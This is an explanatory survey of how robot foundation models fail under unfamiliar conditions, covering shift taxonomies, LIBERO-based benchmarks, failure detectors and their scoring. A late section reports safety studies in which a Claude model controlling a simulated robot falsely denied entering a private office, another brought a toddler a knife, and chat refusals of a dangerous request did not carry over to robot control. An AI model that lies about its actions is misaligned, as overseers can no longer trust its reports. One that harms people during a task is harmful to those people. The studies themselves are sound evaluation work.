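# Out-of-distribution failures in robot foundation models: how they are grouped, built for testing and detected

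## Robot foundation models and what counts as an unfamiliar condition

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that controls a robot across many tasks, such as folding laundry, clearing a table or putting a bowl in a drawer. It learns largely from recordings of people steering robots through such tasks, and it often fails when a room, an object or the wording of an instruction is not in those recordings. Roboticists call such conditions out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data in some stated respect. To study these failures, some researchers change the conditions on purpose and count how often the robot still succeeds. Others test programs that raise an alarm when the scene is unfamiliar or the attempt is going wrong.

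### From camera image to movement

Most of the models in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A developer builds one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text, and training it further until it outputs robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). The term VLA was introduced in 2023 with a model named RT-2.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe in *π0* how the Physical Intelligence model of the same name controls a robot. At each decision, the model takes in two or three camera images, a written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints, and outputs a chunk of 50 future actions. It produces the chunk by refining random noise in ten steps, so two runs from the same scene can move the arm differently. The robot then executes the first part of the chunk without any new images. Arms that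 take 20 commands a second execute 16 actions over 0.8 seconds, and robots that take 50 execute 25 actions over 0.5 seconds. The model then takes in new images and produces a new chunk. If a mug tips over just after the camera images are taken, the arm continues with the old plan for about 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, depending on the robot.

Its successor, described in *π0.5* (2025), takes the same three kinds of input and also outputs chunks. OpenVLA, an older open model used in several detection experiments, is simpler. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) gave it one image and the instruction, and it output a single action of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. Any such model is a policy, meaning that it chooses the robot's next action from the current observation.

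A world-action model is a policy that starts from a video model instead of a vision-language model and predicts both what the cameras will show next and what the robot should do. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa, slightly simplified, a VLA learns π(A | o), the probability of an action chunk A given the current observation and instruction o, while a world-action model learns p(O, A | o), where O is the future images. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) groups the designs by how the prediction feeds into the action. In the most literal design, one network generates a short video of the task going well and a second works out the movements that would produce it, so errors in the video carry over into the movements. Other designs pass on only the video network's internal features, which takes less computation, or generate images and actions together. The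 advantage of starting from a video model is that it has already learned from footage how things move, whereas a VLA learns this only from robot actions. However, video models are weaker at following language.

### Unfamiliar relative to a training set

Shortly before the first VLAs, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) set out the problem in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* and complained that the field had no agreed definition of OOD data. In statistical terms, a distribution shift occurs when the probability distribution of the training examples, P_train, differs from that of the examples the robot meets in use, P_test. Statisticians name several kinds of shift, according to which part of the distribution changes.

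Whether a condition is out-of-distribution depends on the policy's training data. A kitchen at night is unfamiliar to a policy whose demonstrations all took place by day. Pretrained models have at least two training sets, a broad one for pretraining and a much smaller one for fine-tuning on particular tasks. Robustness tests usually define familiar conditions by the fine-tuning set. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, treat the standard scenes of the ten simulated tasks used to fine-tune OpenVLA as familiar, regardless of what else was in the 970,000 robot episodes used to pretrain it.

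One of the running examples in Sinha and colleagues is a household robot arm controlled by a single network from camera to motor. Every home differs from the laboratory, since pots and clothing vary between households and countries. If the network has learned to recognise a pan partly by the kitchen behind it, it may fail to recognise one on a sofa. They also point out that even without a distribution shift, when P_test and P_train are identical, a model can do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set covers thinly. In addition, a robot's inputs are not independent draws, because they arrive in sequence and depend partly on its own earlier movements. If the gripper knocks over a mug, the resulting scene may not appear in any demonstration, even though nobody changed the environment. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) attributes part of the trouble with learned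 policies to errors compounding in this way.

### Shift, failure and alarm

"A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics" (2022) argues that roboticists should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot. A delivery drone can safely overlook an unfamiliar bird in the distance, but it may crash if it overlooks a nearby tree. Work on robot arms needs the same care because it is easy to confuse an unusual input, a policy failure and a detector alarm, any of which can happen without the others.

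A robot's task is to put a mug in a cupboard. One day a new tablecloth makes the camera input unusual, but the robot puts the mug away and no alarm sounds. On another day the kitchen looks just as it did in training, but the gripper closes a centimetre short and the mug stays on the table, again with no alarm. On a third day the scene is familiar and the mug reaches the cupboard, but the monitoring program raises an alarm halfway through.

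In experiments, unfamiliar conditions, failures and alarms often occur separately. Zhu and colleagues ran OpenVLA through 1,400 rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt at a task) under altered conditions, and it succeeded in 751 of them. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran another version of OpenVLA on unaltered scenes, and it failed in 43 of 100 rollouts. The program that Zhu and colleagues built to recognise altered conditions flagged about 31 of 500 unaltered inputs and missed roughly 216 of the 1,400 altered ones.

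If a program had recognised every altered input perfectly and an operator had treated its output as a warning of failure, more than half of the warnings in those 1,400 rollouts would have been false, because 751 rollouts succeeded. This report therefore distinguishes shift detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, from failure detectors, which flag rollouts that are failing or will fail.

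According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent policies can often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to produce errors they cannot recover from. The paper's failure detector therefore pools unfamiliarity over a sliding time window instead of reacting to single images.

### Six groups of shift

Below, a shift is a controlled change that an experimenter makes to test a policy. Most tests use shifts from six groups, though there is no standard list. The right-hand column of the table shows how the seven VLA-Scope categories fit into these groups.

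| Shift group | An example in the kitchen | Categories in Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Lamplight replaces daylight, or someone knocks the camera askew | Background, camera, light, noise |
| Object | A tall glass mug replaces the squat china one from the demonstrations | None |
| Position | The usual mug stands to the left of the sink instead of the right | Layout |
| Instruction | "Put the mug away" becomes "that cup belongs in the cupboard" | Language |
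| Dynamics | The mug is full and therefore heavy, or its handle is greasy | None |
| Robot state | The arm starts folded against its base instead of stretched over the counter | Robot |

Four of the seven categories are visual, and none changes how objects respond to force, so an average over such a suite mostly reflects visual changes. Category boundaries also differ between suites. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO as counting a new colour or texture on an object as an object shift, although it changes only what the robot sees.

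Unlike other shifts, a dynamics shift can be invisible until the robot acts. For example, a full mug and an empty one can look the same to the camera, and the difference first shows when the gripper lifts the mug. A detector that uses only the opening image and the instruction, like the shift detector in VLA-Scope, cannot identify such a difference.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the testing takes place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. It has 130 tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations for each task.

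LIBERO-Spatial has ten tasks. In each, the robot must put the correct one of two identical bowls on a plate, and it can tell them apart only by their locations. LIBERO-Object also has ten tasks, each with a different object to pick up and place. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal keep the objects and their arrangement fixed and change what the robot has to do with them. LIBERO-100 combines these kinds of variation in 90 short tasks and ten long ones. Researchers who test VLAs today mostly use the first three suites and the ten long tasks, now usually called LIBERO-10.

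A short file defines each task. In the file for opening a cabinet's top drawer and putting the bowl in it, the bowl starts somewhere within a five-centimetre square and the cabinet within a two-centimetre square. The rollout counts as a success once the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. An experimenter can move the bowl by editing a few numbers, without changing the success rule.

The narrow squares also make the standard test easy. Developers commonly fine-tune a VLA on a suite's demonstrations and then test it on the same tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, starts from the premise that the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Scores are now clustered near 100%. Kadam and Parsa list 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with a better fine-tuning recipe, and 98.6% for SimVLA, which had no robot pretraining. The suite names "Spatial" and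 "Object" can mislead because they refer to what differs between tasks within a suite. If a VLA was fine-tuned on all ten tasks, the test in either suite includes no new objects and hardly any new layouts.

### A paired test

A high score on familiar scenes is a useful baseline. Experimenters start with the unshifted version of a task, called the nominal condition, and change one factor, such as moving the bowl's starting square twenty centimetres to the left. They then check that the task is still possible, since no policy could fetch a bowl from beyond the arm's reach. Finally, they run the same policy on both versions and measure the effect of the shift as the difference between the two success rates.

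*LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines an altered test as D′ = φ(D; η), where D is the standard set of test scenes, φ is the kind of change and η is its settings. The goal and the success rule must stay the same. All 1,648 altered tasks were checked in six rounds of watching rollouts, and faulty ones were corrected or removed. Altering a test does not always change the success rate. For example, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of both nominal rollouts and rollouts with a reworded instruction.

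Mahato and Ren started both rollouts in each pair from the same stored simulator state and changed only OpenVLA's input image, covering part of it with a black rectangle. This reduced successes from 57 of 100 rollouts to 17 of 100. They also recorded no failures in 100 rollouts after rescaling the image's colours, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images.

Twenty rollouts per task is a typical but small number. Suppose a policy puts the bowl in the drawer in 18 of 20 nominal rollouts and in 9 of 20 after the bowl is moved, so its observed success rate falls from 90% to 45%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 97% for the nominal rollouts and about 26% to 66% for the rollouts with the bowl moved. The policy has almost certainly got worse, but the drop could plausibly be anywhere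 from 16 to 65 percentage points.

Comparing two shifts is even harder. If the robot succeeds in 12 of 20 rollouts under a lighting change, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. That overlaps most of the interval for the moved bowl, so we can't tell from these runs which shift is harder. More rollouts narrow the interval, but slowly. Even with 45 successes in 100 rollouts, it runs from about 36% to 55%.

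Using the same 20 starting states for both versions lets evaluators compare results start by start. For example, the policy might succeed in both versions from 8 starts, only in the nominal version from 10, only in the shifted version from 1, and in neither from 1. The totals are still 18 successes in the nominal version and 9 in the shifted version, but one start went better after the bowl moved, perhaps only because of randomness in the policy's actions.

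### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each rollout a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose three rollouts fail, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four succeed, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three failures, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four successes, a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third failure without adding a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.25 only adds a second false alarm. Some studies use a conformal threshold, which is set from successful rollouts alone to cap false alarms under familiar conditions.

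The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores above a randomly chosen success, so it doesn't depend on the choice of level. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the failure scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC of a shift detector is calculated the same way, with altered inputs in place of failures and unaltered inputs in place of successes. Zhu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.945 for their shift detector, with a true positive rate of 84.57% and a false positive rate of 6.20% at their chosen level.

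A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms, especially when failures are rare. If 10 of 100 rollouts fail, a detector that flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes raises 18 alarms, and half of them are false. Detectors that score every time step have hundreds of chances per rollout to raise a false alarm, so even a 1% false alarm rate per step means about two in 200 steps. The best monitor that Mahato and Ren tested reached an AUROC of 0.972 at distinguishing the steps just before a failure from the other steps of failed rollouts. That figure is probably too high, since the monitor was fitted and tested on the same tasks and starting states. When they set the alarm threshold so that 95% of steps on unaltered scenes scored below it, the monitor still gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per rollout on those scenes.

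## Sorting shifts by what they change for the robot

The six groups above sort shifts by what the experimenter alters, such as the lighting or an object. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how the alteration affects the policy's inputs and outputs. Its taxonomy, ★-Gen (also written STAR-Gen), classifies each shift by whether the robot sees something different at the start, receives a different instruction or has to move differently. Making the kitchen sink red changes only what the robot sees, while moving the carrot also changes the path the arm must take. The taxonomy groups shifts by cause, and a later section covers work that groups failures by what the robot visibly did wrong.

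### The formal conditions

Gao and colleagues describe a task τ by a distribution of starting states p_τ(s₀), an instruction l_τ, and a success function R_τ that returns 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The starting states determine which images the camera may show at the outset, written p_τ(o₀). The definition also needs an expert policy π_E, meaning one that performs the task successfully. An experimenter takes a base task τ and turns it into an altered task τ′. The alteration is:

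- visual if p_τ(o₀) ≠ p_τ′(o₀), so the distribution of first images differs;
- semantic if l_τ ≠ l_τ′, so the instruction differs;
- behavioural if π_E must change its distribution of actions to succeed.

A change can meet any one or more of these three conditions, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 categories. Gao and colleagues consider the seven exhaustive for policies that take images and an instruction as input and output actions. A policy that also senses touch would need more categories.

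The visual condition depends only on how things look at the start of the attempt. A greasy carrot that looks normal is therefore a purely behavioural shift, even though the camera later shows it slipping out of the gripper. The behavioural condition depends on what the expert would do, not on what the policy under test does. If the policy moves the arm to the wrong place because the sink is red, the shift is still only visual, because the expert would have moved as before.

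Under these definitions, a shift's label can depend on the expert, because there are usually several good ways to pick up a carrot and a change that forces one expert to move differently may not affect another. The definitions also ignore the size of a change, so a carrot two centimetres from its usual place gets the same label as one at the far end of the counter. Gao and colleagues considered measuring an "edit distance" between tasks but left it for later work because such distances are hard to define.

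### Seven categories and 22 axes

Within the categories, Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 axes, each a set of similar changes.

| Category | Axes |
|---|---|
| Visual | Image Augmentations (lighting, blur); Visual Scene (surface colours, irrelevant objects); Visual Task Object (colour of an object in the task); Viewpoint (camera position) |
| Semantic | Language Rephrase; Object Properties ("the orange object"); Multi-Object Referencing ("the object in the sink"); Human Affordances ("something to clean up with"); Internet Knowledge (common facts, typing errors) |
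| Behavioural | Hidden Object (mass, friction, fragility); Hidden Scene (friction of a surface) |
| Visual + behavioural | Object Poses; Interacting Scene (clutter, table height); Morphed Objects (size, shape); Robot Embodiment (another arm or gripper); Symmetry (the same task with the other arm) |
| Semantic + behavioural | Motion Adverbs ("slowly"); Spatial Multi-Object (a new destination); Noun Grounding (another object already in view); Action Verbs |
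| Visual + semantic | New Object Property |
| All three | New Object |

The categories follow from the definitions, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are a matter of judgement. They collected the axes from earlier experiments and expect others to add more.

This scheme splits several of the six groups in the previous section. A new colour on an object is visual, a new shape is visual and behavioural, and an entirely new object usually belongs to all three categories. Instruction shifts divide into those that reword the same task and those that set a different one. Dynamics shifts match the purely behavioural category. The robot's starting posture has no axis of its own, since the Robot Embodiment axis covers changes of hardware. An arm that starts folded would be visual and behavioural under the formal conditions, because the folded posture shows in the camera image and the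 arm has to take a different path.

### One task under eight changes

The base task in the table is "put carrot on plate". The right-hand column shows how many times three policies, with five attempts each, succeeded in total in the real-robot study described below. They succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts at the unaltered task.

| Change | Category | Axis | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink is red | Visual | Visual Scene | 9 of 15 |
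| The camera is in a new position | Visual | Viewpoint | 1 of 15 |
| "Put the orange object on the plate" | Semantic | Object Properties | 8 of 15 |
| The carrot is heavier but looks the same | Behavioural | Hidden Object | Not tested |
| The carrot starts in the sink | Visual + behavioural | Object Poses | 13 of 15 |
| "Put carrot in sink" | Semantic + behavioural | Spatial Multi-Object | 13 of 15 |
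| The orange carrot becomes purple, and so does the word in the instruction | Visual + semantic | New Object Property | Not tested |
| A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" | All three | New Object | 4 of 15 |

The purple carrot example needs a slightly different base task, "put the orange carrot on the plate". If the original instruction doesn't mention a colour, it can stay the same when the carrot becomes purple, and the shift is purely visual. So the label depends on the wording of the base task as well as on the physical change.

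A test that involves more categories of shift isn't necessarily harder. The policies did as well as on the base task when the carrot started in the sink, even though the robot had to plan a new movement. With the camera in a new position, they almost always failed, although the correct movement hadn't changed.

### One change at a time

★-Gen covers only what Gao and colleagues call atomic perturbations, which they loosely define as single changes. Changing "pick up plate" to "push the cup" doesn't qualify, because both the object and the action are new. If a robot failed at the new task, it would be unclear whether the object or the action was the cause. Gao and colleagues don't argue for the rule at length, but their experimental procedure suggests that this is the reason for it. They kept objects in nearly the same starting positions, regularly compared the live camera image with the demonstrations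 and corrected any drift, so that the results would reflect only the intended change.

A single change can still fall into several categories. Replacing the carrot with a ball changes the image, the noun in the instruction and the grasp the robot needs, and researchers cannot test the grasp for a ball while the robot still sees a carrot.

This restriction limits what the tests cover, since a real kitchen may differ from the training scenes in many ways at once. Gao and colleagues also ran six conditions that combined two changes. OpenVLA put the knife on the plate in three of five attempts when the knife lay further to the right, three of five when the table was lower, and none of five with both changes. A version of π0 succeeded in all five attempts in each of these three conditions. Five attempts are too few to establish an interaction between the changes, but the OpenVLA result is a reason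 not to assume that a policy that handles two shifts separately can handle them together.

### The BridgeV2-★ experiments

For their main test, BridgeV2-★, Gao and colleagues rebuilt a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations. They used four base tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, putting a knife on a plate, flipping a pot upright and putting a plate in the sink. They started with three policies already trained on Bridge V2: OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA, and a third-party reimplementation of π0. They then trained all three further on Bridge V2 mixed with new demonstrations from the rebuilt scene, ten for each of the carrot and knife tasks and 50 for each of the other two.

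The researchers tested the four base tasks and 55 altered versions, covering 13 of the 22 axes. Each of the three policies attempted each of the 59 conditions five times, for a total of 885 trials, and a person judged whether each trial succeeded. Some alterations were easier to make indirectly. The researchers made the sink look red or green by recolouring its pixels in each camera image before the policy received it, and they raised the robot instead of lowering the table.

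They plot success by axis, and adding up their figures for the individual conditions gives these totals:

| Axis | Category | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 version | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base tasks) | – | 14/20 | 19/20 | 18/20 | 85% |
| Visual Task Object | Visual | 8/15 | 12/15 | 11/15 | 69% |
| Interacting Scene | Visual + behavioural | 13/20 | 7/20 | 17/20 | 62% |
| Visual Scene | Visual | 19/40 | 23/40 | 27/40 | 58% |
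| Object Poses | Visual + behavioural | 19/40 | 22/40 | 22/40 | 53% |
| Language Rephrase | Semantic | 6/20 | 11/20 | 11/20 | 47% |
| Spatial Multi-Object | Semantic + behavioural | 5/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 43% |
| Object Properties | Semantic | 8/20 | 3/20 | 3/20 | 23% |
| Morphed Objects | Visual + behavioural | 4/20 | 3/20 | 7/20 | 23% |
| Multi-Object Referencing | Semantic | 2/20 | 1/20 | 8/20 | 18% |
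| New Object | All three | 4/20 | 3/20 | 4/20 | 18% |
| Internet Knowledge | Semantic | 4/20 | 1/20 | 4/20 | 15% |
| Viewpoint | Visual | 0/20 | 3/20 | 5/20 | 13% |
| Action Verbs | Semantic + behavioural | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 10% |

The policies succeeded in 311 of 825 attempts (38%) across all the altered conditions. Under purely semantic changes, they succeeded in 26%, although all three contain language models whose training data must have included phrases like "the orange object" many times. Gao and colleagues suggest that better language descriptions in the robot data may help more than relying on the language model.

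They also conclude that visual shifts, apart from a new viewpoint, are generally easier than behavioural ones, and advise researchers to concentrate on behaviour. The totals support this only in part. The visual axes average 61% without Viewpoint and 48% with it, the same as the visual-and-behavioural axes. A lower table, which changes the required movement, reduced performance slightly less than new surface colours and irrelevant objects did. Most of the behavioural difficulty came from new shapes, objects and verbs.

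Results also vary widely between conditions on the same axis. All nine successes under Internet Knowledge came from one misspelled instruction, "put knif on plate". The policies failed all 45 attempts in the other three conditions on that axis, which included describing the carrot as the colour of a basketball and the pot as something for boiling water. Under Spatial Multi-Object, they put the carrot in the sink in 13 of 15 attempts but never put the plate on the counter. The π0 version's five successes from a new viewpoint were all with the knife. The ranking at the bottom of the table is therefore unreliable. The gap between three successes in 30 for Action Verbs and eight in 60 for Viewpoint could be due to chance even if every attempt were independent, and attempts at the same condition clearly aren't.

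Gao and colleagues checked whether the categories group similar difficulties together by correlating models' scores on different axes. The average correlation was 0.84 within the visual category, 0.87 within semantic-and-behavioural and 0.36 within visual-and-behavioural, compared with 0.02 between categories. Within the semantic category it was −0.07, so a policy that understood colour words was no more likely to cope with a rephrased verb. These figures come from only a handful of models, but they give little reason to treat language shifts as one kind of difficulty.

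Gao and colleagues also report that adding a larger and more varied set of robot data to OpenVLA's training raised average success on visual-and-behavioural shifts from 0.22 to 0.48, a statistically significant gain. However, their results for the individual conditions suggest that they used the wrong baseline. The 0.22 matches the publicly released OpenVLA before any training on the base tasks. The intended baseline, a model trained only on Bridge V2, succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts (0.43), against 19 of 40 (0.48) for the model with more data. The reported gain therefore reflects the benefit of training on the base tasks, and the benefit of more varied data remains unclear. A larger language model raised success on semantic shifts from 0.18 to 0.35, but this gain was not statistically significant.

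A second study applied ★-Gen to ALOHA 2, a two-armed platform, and to longer tasks such as folding a dress and tightening the cap of a water bottle. The study used 17 base tasks and 68 altered versions on seven axes. The three models were a diffusion policy (which generates actions by refining noise), another reimplementation of π0, and Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary VLA from Google DeepMind. In 390 trials, scored by how much of the task the robot completed, the Google model consistently did best. For example, it could follow instructions translated into a new language, while the other two failed almost completely. Each model had fewer than two attempts per condition on average, so the results are more useful for comparing the models than for ranking the shifts.

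### Checking a test against the training data

In BridgeV2-★, a carrot in a new place counts as a shift because the new demonstrations all have it in roughly the same place. But the policies also learned from the rest of Bridge V2, which might include a carrot in that spot. If it does, the test measures memory more than generalisation. A person can't check a million demonstrations for this, so *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a system called RADAR.

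One scheme sorts tests by comparing them with the training demonstrations. A demonstration is a visual match if its first image could have come from the test scene, and a behavioural match if its movements would be right for the test. A test is in-distribution if at least one demonstration matches in both respects. If none does, the test measures visual generalisation when at least one demonstration matches in behaviour, and behavioural generalisation when none does. Suppose the test is to put a lemon on a plate. It is in-distribution if a demonstration has the same layout in slightly dimmer light. It is visual if the closest demonstration has the lemon in the same place but other objects lying around, and behavioural if every demonstration has the lemon elsewhere. The scheme leaves out changes that affect only the wording of the instruction, which its designers consider less challenging.

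In the first of RADAR's two stages, a VLA turns the opening image and instruction of every demonstration into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from inside the network, and the system keeps the 20 demonstrations whose embeddings are closest to that of the test. The researchers use a VLA because its embeddings should change with differences that matter for movement and stay largely the same otherwise. In one trial, they edited an image of a knife. Replacing the knife with a fork moved the embedding by 0.021 and replacing it with a spoon by 0.064, while changing the knife's position moved it by 0.145. The method can fail when the visual change is extreme. A series of edits that ended with a granite counter moved the embedding by 0.201, more than changing the knife's position did.

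A vision-language model then compares the test with each of the 20 demonstrations along seven ★-Gen axes. If any behavioural axis differs, the demonstration is not a behavioural match. If only visual axes differ, it is a visual variation, and if none differ, it is a full match. The closest match decides the overall label.

The accuracy tests used 2,328 recorded variations of three tasks on ALOHA 2. Each test had training sets with and without matching demonstrations, so the right answer was known. The first stage found at least one of the needed demonstrations over 96% of the time. In the second stage, RADAR with Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right label of three in 92.5% of cases for putting objects on a plate, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress. For the dress, it labelled only a third of the visual cases and a third of the behavioural ones correctly. A slightly larger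 dress or a bag at a different angle is hard to spot in a single overhead photograph.

Many of RADAR's errors make a test look too familiar. Across the three tasks, it wrongly labelled 46 visual and 18 behavioural cases as in-distribution. One mistaken match among the 20 comparisons is enough to cause this error. Requiring two matches raised accuracy on the dress task to 71.0% but lowered it on the plate task to 84.7%, so the best number of matches to require depends on how reliable the comparisons are.

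The researchers also ran RADAR on 35 of the BridgeV2-★ conditions, and its labels agreed with the original ones in 77.1% of cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because RADAR found no demonstration in Bridge V2 itself with the right behaviour for any of the tests. Only the demonstrations of the base tasks affected its labels, and those same demonstrations defined the original labels. The result still suggests that the base tasks were a sensible reference point. On a proprietary set of more than a million ALOHA 2 demonstrations, RADAR labelled some tests as visual because someone was standing in the background, although people had called those tests in-distribution.

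Since RADAR uses only the opening image and the instruction, it can't detect a heavier carrot or any other difference that appears only during the movement. It also has trouble when camera positions differ greatly, and its three labels don't measure how far the robot must generalize beyond its training data. Using RADAR also requires access to that data.

### General-purpose models as robot controllers

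That last requirement is a problem for a new kind of robot controller. In 2026, researchers connected general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT directly to robots without first training them on robot data. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tried this in July with kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. After each movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then produced seven numbers specifying the next movement while the simulator waited. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% across models. The models did far better when they supervised a pretrained VLA, although the pair usually did somewhat worse than the VLA alone. Berman and colleagues conclude that a score depends as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model.

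Direct control soon improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, specified gripper positions itself instead of passing instructions to a robot model. It briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of specialised models including π0.5, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). But it paused for seconds before each movement, which is too long for most robot tasks.

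Developers don't publish these models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether a given kitchen, object or benchmark is new to a model. Researchers can still run paired tests, which compare a model's performance on two versions of a task. But these tests can't show generalisation, because a model that does equally well on both versions may have seen both in training.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a partial solution to this. In its benchmark, each model practises a task on a simulated humanoid for five episodes, then is tested in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote. The testers therefore know what the model practised, but not what it had learned before. However, the rooms, lighting and task details all change together, so a failure in a new scene can't be traced to any one of them.

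In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first by describing the situation in text and then by having the model control a simulated robot in it. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

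Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in real use. The comparison is also far from atomic in the ★-Gen sense, because moving from text to robot replaces a written description with camera images and a single answer with a long series of actions. A model might bring the knife because it misread the scene, a failure of perception. The denials are harder to explain as misperception, since they contradicted what the model itself believed or suspected.

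*SayDo* (2026) similarly compares chat with continuous robot control, using six models and eleven simulated tasks. Its author warns against treating a good score as proof that a model is safe to put on a robot.

Changing fewer things between test conditions can help to locate the cause of a failure. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models' refusals of dangerous requests in chat don't carry over to robot control. It tested the same requests in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. One request, also used in *Inspect Robots* (2026), is to put a "black brick", which is actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. In the text version, the user names the objects, whereas a model controlling the robot normally has to recognise them from the cameras. The experiments therefore included a version in which the model controls the robot but also receives the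 list of objects. If a model refuses with the list and complies without it, it probably hadn't recognised the power bank. If it complies either way, a failure to recognise the power bank can't be the whole explanation.

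## Moved targets and rewritten instructions in LIBERO-PRO

Changing one thing at a time also gave researchers reason to doubt the near-perfect scores on LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as τ = (ℓ, O, E, p₀, G), where ℓ is the instruction, O the objects, E the environment, p₀ the distribution of starting states and G the goal. The standard test differs from training only in p₀, and the difference is so small that a policy could score well by repeating one movement per scene.

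### Building the altered tasks

LIBERO-PRO is an extension of LIBERO with five kinds of shift.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | Colour, texture or size of the objects | Instruction, environment, starting positions, goal |
| Position | The regions where objects start | Instruction, objects, environment, goal |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the instruction | Everything else |
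| Changed task | The instruction and the goal, with new objects where the goal needs them | Environment, starting positions |
| Environment | The room or table | Instruction, objects, starting positions, goal |

Zhou and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each instruction and took the new environments from the five that LIBERO already contains. For changed tasks, they used only objects and actions that appear somewhere in the training data, so that no policy would fail merely because an object or action was new to it. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) report in *RageVLA* that the position test swaps the starting regions of fixed pairs of objects.

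A rollout still succeeds only if it meets the task's goal, or the new goal if the task has been changed. Each policy attempts each task 50 times, so the success rate for a ten-task suite is calculated from 500 rollouts. The score doesn't reflect how a rollout fails, so a zero could mean that the robot mishandled the right object or that it put the wrong one in the basket.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

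In the original tests, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 performed well with paraphrased instructions and mostly well with new object attributes, but failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task changed. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 98% of rollouts with altered objects, 96% with paraphrases, 73% in a new environment, 17% with moved objects and 1% with changed tasks. π0 succeeded in 94% with altered objects, 90% with paraphrases, 29% in a new environment, and 0% with either moved objects or changed tasks.

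The benchmark's overall score averages all five kinds of shift, which makes a policy that repeats its training movements look more capable than it is. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall without solving any of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

Suite averages can also hide large differences between tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts after objects moved, but hardly any task had a rate near that. It put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of attempts and the bowl in the top drawer in 94%, but never put the bowl on the plate or on the stove. OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt at all four tasks, so π0.5 didn't succeed at the first two simply because the old movement still worked. π0's results were just as uneven in a new environment, where it put the bowl on the stove in 98% of attempts but never opened the middle drawer.

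In June 2026, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* reported new rollouts of π0.5, run to test failure detectors. The table shows the percentage of successful rollouts in that paper and in the 2025 results for moved objects.

| Suite | Position, 2025 | Position, 2026 | Environment, 2026 | Object attributes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 20 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 97.8 |
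| LIBERO-Object | 17 | 21.0 | 75.8 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 38 | 32.8 | 51.6 | 84.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | 8 | 11.0 | 70.8 | 66.6 |

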